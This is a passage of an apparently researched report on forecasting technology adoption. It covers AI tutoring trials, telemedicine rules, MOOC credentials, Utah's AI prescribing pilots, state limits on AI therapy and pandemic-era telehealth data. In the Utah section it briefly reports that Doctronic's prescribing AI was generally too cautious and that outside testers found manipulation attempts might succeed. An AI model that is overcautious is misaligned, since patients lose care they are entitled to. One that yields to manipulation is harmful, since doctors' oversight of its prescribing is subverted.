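The contrast between fields is more persuasive. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. A biologist with a predicted protein function still has to make the protein and test it in a living system, and Hall reports no comparable acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can so far run mainly certain kinds of chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate. The fields differ in other ways, such as how much good training data they have, but the biggest difference is probably how hard it is to test an answer.

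OpenAI's data on its own users give a rough idea of which work AI reaches. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, the scientist came back to clarify, check or revise the answer. These are shares of messages rather than hours, so they don't measure s. OpenAI also surveyed scientists, and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would finish research tasks faster. That is a forecast about a, but how much discovery speeds up will also depend on how much of the work remains in the laboratory.

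### Whether AI tutors supply what MOOCs lacked

In 2019 Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente offered the history of MOOCs as a warning about the next technology promoted for education, and gave AI as a possible example. Unlike a recorded lecture, an AI tutor can answer questions at any hour, explain a point in a different way, set practice problems and comment on the student's attempt. Recent trials have measured how much difference this makes and whether students use it.

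The largest trial, by Li, Bray and colleagues (2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*), had encouraging results. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied maths, statistics and business subjects, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors, coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term. They compared exam results with those of earlier years, using only exams that students sat without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

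Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the student-level analysis and by 0.26 in the class-level analysis. An effect of 0.3 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The 95% interval for the student-level result is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. The trial was also too small to show which tools worked, and instructors who had just built something new may have taught with more enthusiasm.

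The researchers found no change in attendance, homework or other measures of engagement, so the AI apparently helped students get more out of roughly the effort they were already making. One instructor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". All the students also had a teacher, deadlines, a supervised exam and credit towards a degree. The trial shows that AI can improve a course that already has the parts MOOCs lacked, but it did not test AI in a course without them.

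Younger pupils working with an AI tutor largely on their own behaved much like MOOC students. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 primary school pupils in two American school districts. Pupils in the control groups had scheduled time to use the tutor by themselves, but 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Across all control pupils and all weeks, use averaged about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, while the provider recommended thirty. The pupils who used it tended to be the stronger readers.

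Robinson and colleagues gave the other pupils a human helper, who checked in with them, encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school programme staff in one district and middle-school pupils in the other. Use rose by one minute a week in the first district and by just over four in the second, even though the helpers spent part of each session talking. Unsurprisingly, reading scores did not improve, since the extra practice over the whole trial came to about 22 minutes in one district and 98 in the other. The trials show that motivation was the bottleneck, but the helpers did too little to remove it, so the trials can't show whether the tutor would have worked for pupils who used it properly.

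Other trials point in different directions:

| Trial | Students | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) | 929 pupils revising for GCSE science, the English exams at 16 | Scores 0.33 standard deviations higher than with ordinary revision | 31% left before the final test, more of them from the control group |
| *AI Tutors in Higher Education* | About 450 undergraduates, in person and online | No significant effect on interest, engagement or achievement | Too few students to rule out a small effect |
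| *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) | Students at Harvard | More learning than in a class built around active exercises | A short trial at a very selective university |

Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* is favourable, based on four randomised trials that all found substantial learning gains. Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, which promotes tutoring in schools, is more cautious. It concludes that the best results so far come from tools that advise human tutors, who decide what to do with the advice. This conclusion relies partly on Robinson and colleagues' trials, so it is not entirely independent evidence.

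Much of the disagreement among the trials disappears once they are sorted by the setting in which students used the AI tutor. Students gained mostly where a school or university already required them to attend and sit an exam, and where the tutor added to other sources of help. The undergraduate trial with no effect is an exception, so embedding a tutor in a course is not enough by itself. Nearly a third of the GCSE pupils dropped out of their trial, even though they had a national exam ahead of them. AI tutors have clearly taken over more of teaching than recorded lectures did. But none of these trials tested an AI tutor as a replacement for a whole course, with no teacher and no credit at the end, which is the use that would threaten a university's enrolment.

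## Institutional frictions: payment, licences and credentials

A technology can do the whole job and still go unused. A doctor who treats patients by video needs an insurer that will pay for the appointment and a licence that is valid where the patient is. A student who has learned calculus online needs a college that will count it towards a degree. Rules like these are easy to blame for a failed forecast, because nobody can see how much people would have used the technology without them. The best evidence of their effect comes from places where one of them was missing.

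### What Medicare paid for before 2020

In the mid-1990s Medicare paid for most consultations only if the doctor and patient met face to face. The Institute of Medicine called this a major frustration for many telemedicine advocates. Congress loosened the rule in 1997, and from 1999 Medicare paid for some video consultations with patients in rural areas that were short of health professionals. The specialist had to share the fee with the doctor who referred the patient. In 2000 Congress replaced that scheme with conditions that changed little until the government suspended most of them in March 2020.

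| Condition | What Medicare required |
|---|---|
| Area | The patient was in a rural county or a rural area short of health professionals |
| Building | The patient was in a clinic, hospital or similar site, and almost never at home |
| Provider | A doctor, nurse practitioner, psychologist or member of a few other listed professions gave the care |
| Medium | The appointment was by live video; stored images counted only in trial programmes in Alaska and Hawaii |
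| Service | The service was on a list that Medicare updated each year |

The area condition excluded most Medicare patients, since about four in five live in or near cities. The building condition took away much of the convenience for the rest, who had to travel to a local clinic to see a distant specialist on a screen. The clinic received only about $25 for providing the room and equipment. The main argument for the limits was that patients might add easy video appointments to their usual visits, and Medicare would have to pay for both. In 2018 Congress made exceptions for strokes, home dialysis and addiction treatment.

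In 2016 about 90,000 of the 35 million people on traditional Medicare used telehealth, or a quarter of one percent. That year the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which employs its own doctors and does not depend on a fee for each visit, gave about 12% of its patients some care by telehealth. The VA's figure includes home monitoring and stored images, which exaggerates the difference but is unlikely to explain all of a nearly fiftyfold gap. The difference in payment probably explains part of it. The VA's central management also bought the equipment, and its doctors needed only one state licence to work in any VA clinic in the country.

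Removing a single condition had much less effect. Rural Medicare patients already met the area condition, yet under 1% of them used telemedicine in 2019. Private insurers did not have to follow Medicare's conditions, but members of the large insurer that Barnett and colleagues studied rarely used telemedicine either. A forecaster who thought only Medicare's rules were holding telemedicine back would have expected far more use in both groups.

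### Why radiology went first

Radiologists sent images over telephone lines long before most doctors had considered telemedicine. In 1948 a team transmitted X-ray images 24 miles between West Chester and Philadelphia, and radiologists in Montreal built a similar system in the 1950s. By the mid-1990s teleradiology seemed to be the most common form of telemedicine, apart from telephone calls and faxes.

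The Institute of Medicine gave three reasons. Hospitals had long sent films by post or courier to outside radiologists for second opinions or holiday cover, so many radiologists already read images of patients they never met. CT and MRI scanners relied on computers, so radiologists got used to digital images early. Medicare also paid radiologists for reading an image without meeting the patient, which the Institute of Medicine thought particularly important.

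The payment rule partly reflected how radiologists already worked. Medicare had no reason to require a face-to-face meeting for a service that had rarely involved one. Teleradiology therefore needed very little institutional change, since the same specialist did the same work for the same fee and digital transmission replaced only the courier. The University of Iowa, for example, added digital transmission to an established film service in 1987, and in one experimental programme it provided 80% of the radiology cover for a 30-bed rural hospital.

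Like radiologists, dermatologists can make many diagnoses from a picture. Nesbitt (2012), in *The Evolution of Telehealth*, reports that studies since the 1990s had found high agreement between diagnoses made in person and at a distance, and that the barriers to adoption had "a lot to do with reimbursement". Outside Alaska and Hawaii, Medicare would not pay dermatologists for looking at stored photographs, though it paid radiologists for looking at stored scans. The comparison isn't perfect, because dermatologists often need to feel the skin or cut out a sample. Radiologists had also promoted a shared standard, DICOM, for sending and storing images, while Nesbitt complained that many video units in doctors' offices could not communicate with each other.

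### Licences across state lines

American states license doctors separately, and a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is during the appointment. A cardiologist in Philadelphia therefore needs a New Jersey licence to see a patient at home in New Jersey by video. Each application costs hundreds of dollars, requires proof of training and past employment, and can take months.

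The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which began issuing licences in 2017, makes it faster for doctors to get licensed in several states. A doctor with a clean record and a specialty certificate applies once through a home state, pays a $700 fee, and then buys a licence from each other state where they want to practise. More than 40 states had joined by 2025, though not California or New York. Doctors still need a separate licence for each state, whereas under the equivalent agreement for nurses, one licence is valid in every member state.

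Licensing probably mattered less than payment for ordinary clinics. A family doctor who offers video appointments to existing patients, most of whom live nearby, needs no new licence. Separate state licences mainly hinder national companies and specialists with patients across the country. Each licence is a fixed cost, which a large business can afford. Companies that read scans overnight for hospitals obtained licences in dozens of states for each radiologist, because one radiologist could read thousands of scans a year. A psychiatrist with only one patient who has moved to Ohio has too little work there to cover the cost of a licence.

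State medical boards can also block telemedicine through their rules on good practice. In 2015 the Texas board adopted a rule that doctors must generally examine a patient in person before prescribing by telephone or video. The rule could have kept Teladoc, a national company that sold such consultations, out of one of the largest states. Teladoc sued, arguing that a board of practising doctors was shutting out competitors, and a federal judge put the rule on hold within weeks. It never took full effect, and Texas dropped the in-person requirement by law in 2017.

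### Why a MOOC certificate was not a degree

A MOOC certificate showed that someone had finished a course, but it counted towards a degree only if a college chose to accept it. Private bodies called accreditors check a college's teaching, staff and finances, and the federal government gives student grants and loans only to students at accredited colleges. The MOOC companies had no accreditation, and working through an accredited college would not always make their students eligible for aid, because federal rules bar aid for a programme if an unaccredited organisation provides half or more of it.

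Students have trouble moving credits even between accredited colleges. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that students who changed colleges lost 43% of their credits on average, and that those who moved from a for-profit college to a public one lost 94%. Colleges were much less likely to give credit for a certificate from a company that was not a college.

California nearly removed this obstacle by law. In 2013, when some 470,000 students were on waiting lists at the state's community colleges, Darrell Steinberg, the leader of the state senate, proposed a bill, SB 520. It would have required public colleges to give credit for approved online versions of up to 50 of the most crowded introductory courses, including versions from outside companies. Faculty organisations objected that the bill would hand control of the curriculum to private firms. Steinberg weakened it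 and the senate passed it, but he put it on hold that summer because the public universities and community colleges had promised to expand their own online courses and the state budget included money for this. He never revived the bill, but the threat of outside competition led the existing colleges to teach more online.

Credit alone would not have made MOOCs succeed. In 2012 Colorado State University's online campus offered credit to anyone who finished Udacity's introductory computer science course and passed a supervised exam. The exam cost $89, compared with over $1,000 for the university's own course. A year later nobody had taken up the offer. In 2015 Arizona State University and edX let people take first-year courses free and pay for credit only after passing. Under 1% of the roughly 34,000 people who enrolled in the early courses became eligible for credit. Most students had the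 same trouble finishing as other MOOC students, and the offer of credit did not make up for the lack of support.

Credentials mattered much more when they came with a complete programme. Georgia Tech's online master's programme, which opened in 2014 at about $7,000, gave its graduates an ordinary Georgia Tech degree. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais compared applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off. Those above it were much more likely to enrol in any formal education, and few of those below it went to another programme instead, so the degree mostly reached people who would not otherwise have studied. Christensen would have expected such people to be the first to take up online courses, but here they enrolled at an established university rather than with a new competitor.

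### Absorption by existing institutions

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded from the history of MOOCs that new education technologies are "rarely, perhaps never, disruptive", because existing institutions domesticate them. They took the idea from the historian Larry Cuban, whose 1986 book *Teachers and Machines* described how schools had responded to film, radio and television. On this view, a school uses a new technology for the jobs it already does and ignores the parts that would require a different kind of school.

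The MOOC companies had planned to avoid competing with existing institutions. Koller described Coursera's plan as a "blue ocean strategy", meaning that it would create a market without competitors by serving people with no access to higher education. When those people did not stay or pay, the companies turned to professionals who wanted a master's degree from a well-known university. Udacity made the first agreement to offer such a degree, with Georgia Tech, and edX was the last of the big providers to follow, in October 2018.

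Companies such as 2U, Wiley and Pearson had been running universities' online degrees for about twenty years by then. The MOOC companies' advantage was price. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente expected their degrees to cost a quarter to half as much as typical American online professional degrees, because they would have larger classes, fewer live sessions and more automatic marking. An online MBA from the University of Illinois cost $22,000. The university kept control of admission and the degree, and the MOOC company worked as its supplier, though it had hoped to compete with it.

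Something similar happened in medicine. In the 1990s five academic medical centres, including Emory and the University of California at San Francisco, set up a joint teleradiology company, Telequest. The Institute of Medicine attributed such ventures partly to spare capacity, and thought hospitals saw telemedicine as a way to reach new markets.

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's rule is hard to disprove, since almost any technology that schools adopt can count as domesticated. It is also a poor guide to how much will change. Online study has grown a great deal even though existing colleges provide most of it. Existing institutions' tendency to absorb new technology is better evidence about who will provide a new service than about how many people will use it.

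Existing institutions are likely to absorb a newcomer when they control something the newcomer needs and cannot easily get. Universities controlled degrees and access to federal aid. Napster's successors needed permission from the record companies to sell music, but those companies could not stop people from copying it. Students could copy lectures just as freely, but they could not earn credit by doing so.

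### Rules that protect people and rules that give way

Some frictions are responses to harm rather than mere inertia. In 2001 a California teenager, Ryan Haight, died after taking painkillers prescribed over the internet by a doctor who had never met him. In 2008 Congress passed a law named after Haight that generally required an in-person examination before a doctor could prescribe controlled drugs online. The law also made legitimate remote treatment harder, especially for addiction and attention disorders.

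Online colleges had a similar history. In 1992, after a series of scandals at correspondence schools, Congress barred colleges from federal student aid if they taught more than half their courses at a distance or had more than half their students studying that way. This "50% rule" excluded fully online universities from federal aid. Congress began to grant exceptions in 1998 and repealed the limit for online courses in 2006. The boom in for-profit colleges lasted until about 2011, and its collapse left many students in debt. A forecaster who saw the rule only as an obstacle to progress would have expected the growth but not the collapse.

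Caution also has educational grounds. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite research in which students typically did worse in online courses than on campus, and students from poor families or whose parents had not been to college had the most trouble. But accreditation is a weak safeguard. One accreditor approved campuses of both Corinthian and ITT, two chains that failed, and the Department of Education withdrew its recognition of that accreditor only in 2016, after Corinthian had closed.

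How long a rule lasts depends a good deal on who gains from it and who can change it. The Texas rule lasted two years against a company with money for lawyers. The 50% rule lasted 14 years, and Medicare's conditions for telemedicine lasted nearly 20 before an emergency removed most of them within weeks. These periods vary too much for a forecaster to assume a standard delay.

### Rules on AI that prescribes

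AI now faces many of the same rules, and Utah has gone furthest in relaxing them. Since 2024 the state's Office of AI Policy has been able to suspend a state rule for one company and one product for up to a year, with up to two extensions of a year each. The agency that regulates the profession must agree. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the main medical pilots:

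| Company | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric prescriptions |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels |
| Expect Fitness | Plan pelvic floor exercises for adult women |

None of the AI systems may prescribe controlled drugs. Every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. The state has therefore relaxed the rules about what the doctor must do for each patient but kept the doctor legally responsible.

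When Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, Fortune described it as AI prescribing with "no doctor required" (Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). Ten months later, in November 2026, the pilot was still in the first of its three phases, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy (Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). In the second phase a clinician reviews each renewal soon after it is sent, and in the third a clinician checks only a sample. A forecaster who counted the announcement as adoption would have been at least ten months early.

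On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately, on the grounds that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision, and noted that the board's role was only advisory. The Texas licensing board, by contrast, had been able to write its own rule in 2015.

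The state has nevertheless tightened the terms. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total, which averaged little more than one for each of the about 190 drugs on the list. It now needs 250 renewals for each group of drugs, and the state has removed two drugs from the list.

Even the stricter thresholds can miss rare mistakes. Legion Health's AI must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time on its first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, before the state reduces the checks to monthly samples, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Suppose such a system makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals. The chance that none appears in the first 250 is

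0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

and the chance that none appears in all 1,250 is still about 0.29. A regulator who wants to rule out rare harms needs many thousands of cases, which makes some delay reasonable even if the AI is very good.

The early results are encouraging but limited. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI was generally too cautious. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers found that deliberate attempts to manipulate the system might succeed.

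Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting the AI issue initial prescriptions. A doctor approves them for the first 100 patients, reviews them daily after they are issued in a stage covering 500 patients, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who points out that a state can suspend only its own rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration might still regard the software as a medical device that needs approval.

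The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that doctors' review would become intermittent as pilots advanced. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but expects permissions to expand faster than people intend (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). Yet the pilots would matter economically because of reduced checking, since the AI saves little of a doctor's time if the doctor must approve every renewal. A doctor who checked one in ten could supervise up to ten times as many renewals.

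Other attempts to open the profession to AI have failed so far. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model law that would license companies to diagnose and prescribe by AI without a human supervising each case. If the state took longer than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would automatically get a provisional licence (Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026)). Versions in Idaho and Iowa did not pass in 2026. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe where a state authorises it and the federal regulator has approved the product. It went to committee in January 2025 (ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025)). The American Medical Association, doctors' main professional body, opposes licences for AI (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). Its members have a financial as well as a professional interest in that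 position.

### State limits on AI therapy

Seven states had moved in the opposite direction on therapy as of November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Their laws differ considerably in what they forbid. Most of the details below come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

| State | Enacted | What the law forbids |
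|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2025 | Claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois | 2025 | Therapy by anyone except a licensed professional; AI that communicates with clients as a therapist |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | April 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | June 2026 | AI therapy chatbots |
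| Vermont | June 2026 | AI that delivers mental health services independently |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Therapy by anyone except a licensed professional; AI that makes its own treatment decisions |

The Illinois law is the model for several others. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows therapists to use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but not to let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or write a treatment plan that the therapist has not reviewed. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Colorado also bars insurers from paying for psychotherapy by an AI system, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

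These laws apply mainly to services that call themselves therapy. The Illinois act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and people in the state can still talk to a general chatbot about their problems. The laws will probably limit the number of licensed, insured AI therapy services much more than the number of people who turn to AI for emotional support. Visit and billing data would miss most of this informal use.

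States have taken different approaches to AI in mental health care. In 2026, California's governor vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). Utah permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data.

Mental health care relies on conversation, which made it telemedicine's strongest field and also lets a chatbot attempt more of a therapist's job than of a surgeon's. States have restricted AI most in this specialty, where it could otherwise spread fastest. If legislators generally respond to what a technology can do, forecasts that estimate capability and friction separately and multiply them will overstate adoption in the most exposed occupations.

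### Rules that a course must have a human instructor

No general American law requires a human to teach every course, but the federal student aid rules come close. An online course must include "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors, or it counts as a correspondence course, for which aid is limited. Regulations in force since July 2021 define an instructor as an individual who is responsible for delivering the course content and has the qualifications that the college's accreditor requires. Courses taught only by an AI tutor would probably fail this test.

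In 2017 the Department of Education's inspector general concluded that Western Governors University, an online university that Horn has held up as a disruptor, had too little interaction between students and qualified instructors to satisfy the rule. The inspector general recommended that it repay $713 million in federal aid. The university divides a professor's job among several specialists, many of whom the auditors did not count as instructors. In 2019 the department decided not to ask for the money, partly because its own guidance had been unclear.

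California went further for its community colleges in 2024, passing a law that requires the instructor of record to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for teaching staff. States have differed on schools. In December 2024 Arizona approved an online charter school, Unbound Academy, in which pupils spend about two hours a day on academic lessons with adaptive software and adults act as guides. Pennsylvania rejected an application from the same group a month later.

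These rules allow extensive use of AI. The federal definition sets no limit on how many students one instructor may have, so a college could teach much larger classes by having an AI tutor answer most questions while a qualified person gives feedback on assignments and holds scheduled discussions. A company that needs no federal aid can do without the instructor, as the MOOC companies did, but its students would then earn only certificates that colleges need not accept.

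## The pandemic as a test of which obstacles mattered

Within weeks in March 2020, American regulators suspended many of their telemedicine rules, just as clinics closed to most patients. Colleges sent students home, and the Department of Education let colleges move courses online without the usual approval. Economists call this a natural experiment, because outside events, rather than a researcher, change the conditions. If payment rules had been the main obstacle to telemedicine, its use should have jumped when regulators suspended them and stayed high for as long as the suspension lasted.

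The pandemic is an imperfect test because the rules changed in the same weeks as the closures. But clinics reopened while most of Medicare's waivers remained, and in autumn 2025 the old payment rules returned for 43 days while clinics stayed open. Comparing these periods separates the effects of the obstacles better than looking at spring 2020 alone.

### How much care moved to the screen

*Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), a study by ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, lists the changes to telehealth policy. From 6 March 2020, Medicare paid for telehealth appointments with patients anywhere in the country, including at home. It accepted telephone calls for some services, let more professions offer telehealth, and paid as much as for an office visit. The department also relaxed enforcement of its privacy rules, so doctors could use FaceTime or Skype.

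The two published figures for telehealth's peak in April 2020 differ because they cover different visits. *Telehealth and Outpatient Utilization* (2025) reports that telehealth made up 41.0% of all Medicare evaluation and management visits, the billing category that covers most ordinary appointments. ASPE's figure of 43.5% covers only primary care, where the weekly share rose from about 0.1% in February to 45.9% in mid-April.

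Both figures exaggerate how much care moved to telehealth, because Medicare patients' total primary care visits had fallen from about 4.9 million a week in February to 2.6 million in the week when telehealth's share peaked. In-person visits had fallen by about 3.5 million a week, and telehealth replaced roughly a third of them. In its busiest week, telehealth handled 1.28 million visits, about 26% of February's normal volume. Patients postponed many of the other visits, so the 26% doesn't show how much care telemedicine could have handled. But it is a better starting point than 43.5% for estimating telemedicine's share of care under the most favourable conditions it has ever had.

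Many of these appointments were by telephone rather than video. ASPE reports that phone calls made up about a third of Medicare's telehealth visits in the first month. In a survey that autumn, 56% of the Medicare patients who had used telehealth had used only the telephone, according to KFF's *Medicare and Telehealth*.

Early estimates of the lasting level were far too high. In July 2020 ASPE thought telehealth's share of primary care had levelled off at 19.9% by the beginning of June. It also cited an April survey in which about 300 practitioners expected telehealth to make up 21% of their patient contacts after the pandemic. The share across all of medicine has settled at less than a third of that.

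### Why use fell while the waivers stayed

Telehealth made up nearly one in ten Medicare outpatient visits in the second half of 2021, and between 5.7% and 7.0% by 2023–24, according to the University of Michigan's *Telehealth flexibilities didn't send Medicare visits soaring despite worries*. The share of patients who used telehealth at all fell from 48% in 2020 to 34% in 2021, 25% in 2023 and 23% in 2025, according to the *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

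Medicare's telehealth waivers outlasted the public health emergency, which ended in May 2023, because Congress kept extending them. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) covers their history up to the shutdown.

| Date | What happened to the waivers |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Began, for as long as the public health emergency lasted |
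| December 2022 | Extended to the end of 2024 |
| December 2024 | Extended to 31 March 2025 |
| March 2025 | Extended to 30 September 2025 |
| 1 October 2025 | Lapsed when the government shut down |
| November 2025 | Restored, with back pay, to 30 January 2026 |
| February 2026 | Restored after a few days' lapse, to the end of 2027 |

Medicare's payment rules were suspended when telemedicine use fell, so they can't have caused the fall. Payment may still explain part of why use isn't higher, and the best evidence comes from states that make insurers pay the same for telehealth as for office visits. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?*, a review of research on these laws, reports that telehealth peaked at 61% of visits in community health centres. A year later it was 42% in states with equal payment and 29% in the others. In another study, the telemedicine share in early 2023 was 2.5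 percentage points higher with equal payment, a large difference given a national share of about 5%. Other studies in the review found no effect. States that pass such laws may already have favoured telemedicine, so the true effect is probably smaller than these gaps.

A preference for in-person care is a simpler explanation for most of the fall. In 2023 Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues reported that experiences of video care were positive, but that physicians and patients preferred in-person care for the future. Kane's survey found the same preference among doctors whose practices held no remote visits. People who are satisfied with a video appointment can still choose the clinic once it reopens, so high satisfaction scores in 2020 were a poor guide to later use.

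The need to examine patients also matters. Medicare suspended the same rules for every specialty, but telemedicine use remained much higher in mental health care than in the rest of medicine. In April 2020, psychiatrists were already holding 60% of their appointments remotely, compared with 8% for cancer and blood specialists, according to industry data that ASPE cites.

Video also has to fit into a clinic's working day. Harrop (2025), writing for an association of medical practice managers, lists technology fatigue, doubts about examining patients by video and gaps in malpractice insurance among the problems. In the association's July 2025 poll, 44% of the practices that offered telehealth said they were doing less of it than a year earlier, and 20% said they were doing more. All the waivers were still in force at the time, though the poll had only 270 responses.

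Some obstacles did return. Most states ended their emergency waivers of licensing rules, and *From Expansion to Expiration*, a review of the federal waivers, found that patients treated across state lines were then less likely to get telemedicine. The change affects only a minority of patients. In addition, about 12 million Americans can't use telehealth because broadband is slow or unavailable where they live, according to Wicklund (2026), *Broadband still a barrier to telehealth adoption, study finds*. But connections were no better in April 2020, so they can help explain why use never went higher, not why it fell.

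Advocates put more weight on uncertainty about the law. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that repeated short extensions forced clinics to plan staff and equipment around a service that might disappear. AMA's *The case for permanent telehealth policy and expanded access to virtual care* makes the same argument, which is plausible for large investments but doesn't fit the timing very well. The waivers were most secure in 2023 and 2024, after a two-year extension, and use stayed flat. Congress made Medicare's coverage of mental health care at home permanent in 2021, yet telehealth's share of behavioural health visits fell from about 40% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, by the AMA's figures. Dartmouth Health and Mass General Brigham, two large hospital groups, are now cutting back their virtual care, even though the waivers are guaranteed until the end of 2027. Experts blame tight budgets and unrealistic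 expectations, according to Vaidya's *In a challenging financial landscape, health systems adjust virtual care programs* (2026).

### The lapse in autumn 2025

The waivers expired on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not passed a spending bill. Medicare returned to its pre-2020 telehealth rules for most patients, according to Foley & Lardner's *Medicare telehealth flexibilities have expired* (2025). It still covered mental health care at home, but new patients now needed an in-person visit first. The lapse most affected people who have Medicare because of a disability. Nearly 30% of them had used telehealth in the first quarter of the year, compared with about 11% of those who qualify by age, according to Roll Call's *Doctors cancel telehealth appointments as Medicare coverage lapses* (2025).

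Mehrotra and colleagues measured the effect in the records of health systems that use Epic's software. For patients on traditional Medicare, telemedicine's share of office visits was 24% lower in the first 17 days of October than in the previous three months, and in some states it fell by nearly 40% or more. For patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare funds, the share fell by 13%, even though those plans could offer their own telehealth benefits. The researchers attribute the declines to doctors' uncertainty about whether Medicare would pay them later. They had no comparison group outside Medicare, so some of the decline may have been seasonal.

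About three quarters of telemedicine therefore continued for at least two weeks after the old rules came back. Some of it was mental health care, and some came from clinics betting that Congress would eventually pay them. The full drop was probably larger, because the data end just as some hospitals were becoming less willing to wait. Johns Hopkins continued at first but stopped scheduling new Medicare telehealth visits on 16 October, according to PBS's *Medicare patients go without needed treatment as government shutdown disrupts telehealth*.

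The law that ended the shutdown in November restored payment back to 1 October, and practices could submit the claims they had held (Solis, 2025, *Update on Medicare telehealth claims processing*). The waivers expired again at the end of January 2026, but a law signed on 3 February restored them until 31 December 2027 and covered the gap retroactively (Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health, *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*). The waivers are still temporary, but their new deadline is separate from the government's funding deadlines, so another budget dispute is less likely to interrupt payment, according to the speech and hearing professionals' association ASHA (2026).

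These periods can be set side by side:

| | 2019 | April 2020 | 2023–24 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's old payment rules | In force | Suspended | Suspended | Mostly back |
| Clinics | Open | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Equipment and experience | Rare | Improvised | Common | Common |
| Telehealth share of Medicare outpatient visits | 0.1% | 41.0% | 5.7–7.0% | About a quarter below the summer's |

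Between April 2020 and 2023–24, clinics reopened while the rules stayed the same, and telemedicine's share of visits fell by about 35 percentage points. Closures and fear of infection therefore account for most of the peak. The remaining rise since 2019, about six points, came from looser rules together with new equipment and experience. The lapse in the looser rules offers a rough way to separate these causes, and it suggests that the rules alone did not account for most of that rise. But doctors who expect Medicare to pay them later behave differently from doctors who know it won't pay, so a permanent return to the old rules would surely have cut use by much more than a quarter.

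### Online courses after the campuses reopened

The share of American college students taking at least one online course doubled from about 37% in autumn 2019 to 74.1% in autumn 2020, according to On EdTech. It fell when campuses reopened, but only to 54.8% in 2024, although many people had expected the unpopularity of emergency teaching over Zoom to put students and lecturers off online courses. *Post-Pandemic, Online Ed Has 'Staying Power'* (Palmer, 2026) gives slightly lower figures of 36% in 2019, 73.4% in 2020 and nearly 54% in 2024, from federal data on a wider set of 5,615 institutions.

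Comparing 2024 with 2019 overstates the pandemic's effect, because online study was already growing by about 1.6 percentage points a year. At that pace it would have reached about 45% by 2024. Only about 10 points of the 18-point rise since 2019, or some two million students, exceed the earlier trend.

This excess may be growth that came early rather than the permanent upward shift On EdTech calls it. The share of students with no online courses fell by only half a point between 2023 and 2024, a third of the pre-pandemic pace. If the pre-pandemic trend would have continued and the current pace holds, the actual share will meet the old trend line in the early 2030s. It is too early to tell whether the pandemic raised the level that online study will eventually reach or only sped up growth toward the same level. The old trend might also have slowed without the pandemic, as S-curves do, in which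 case the lasting effect is larger than 10 points.

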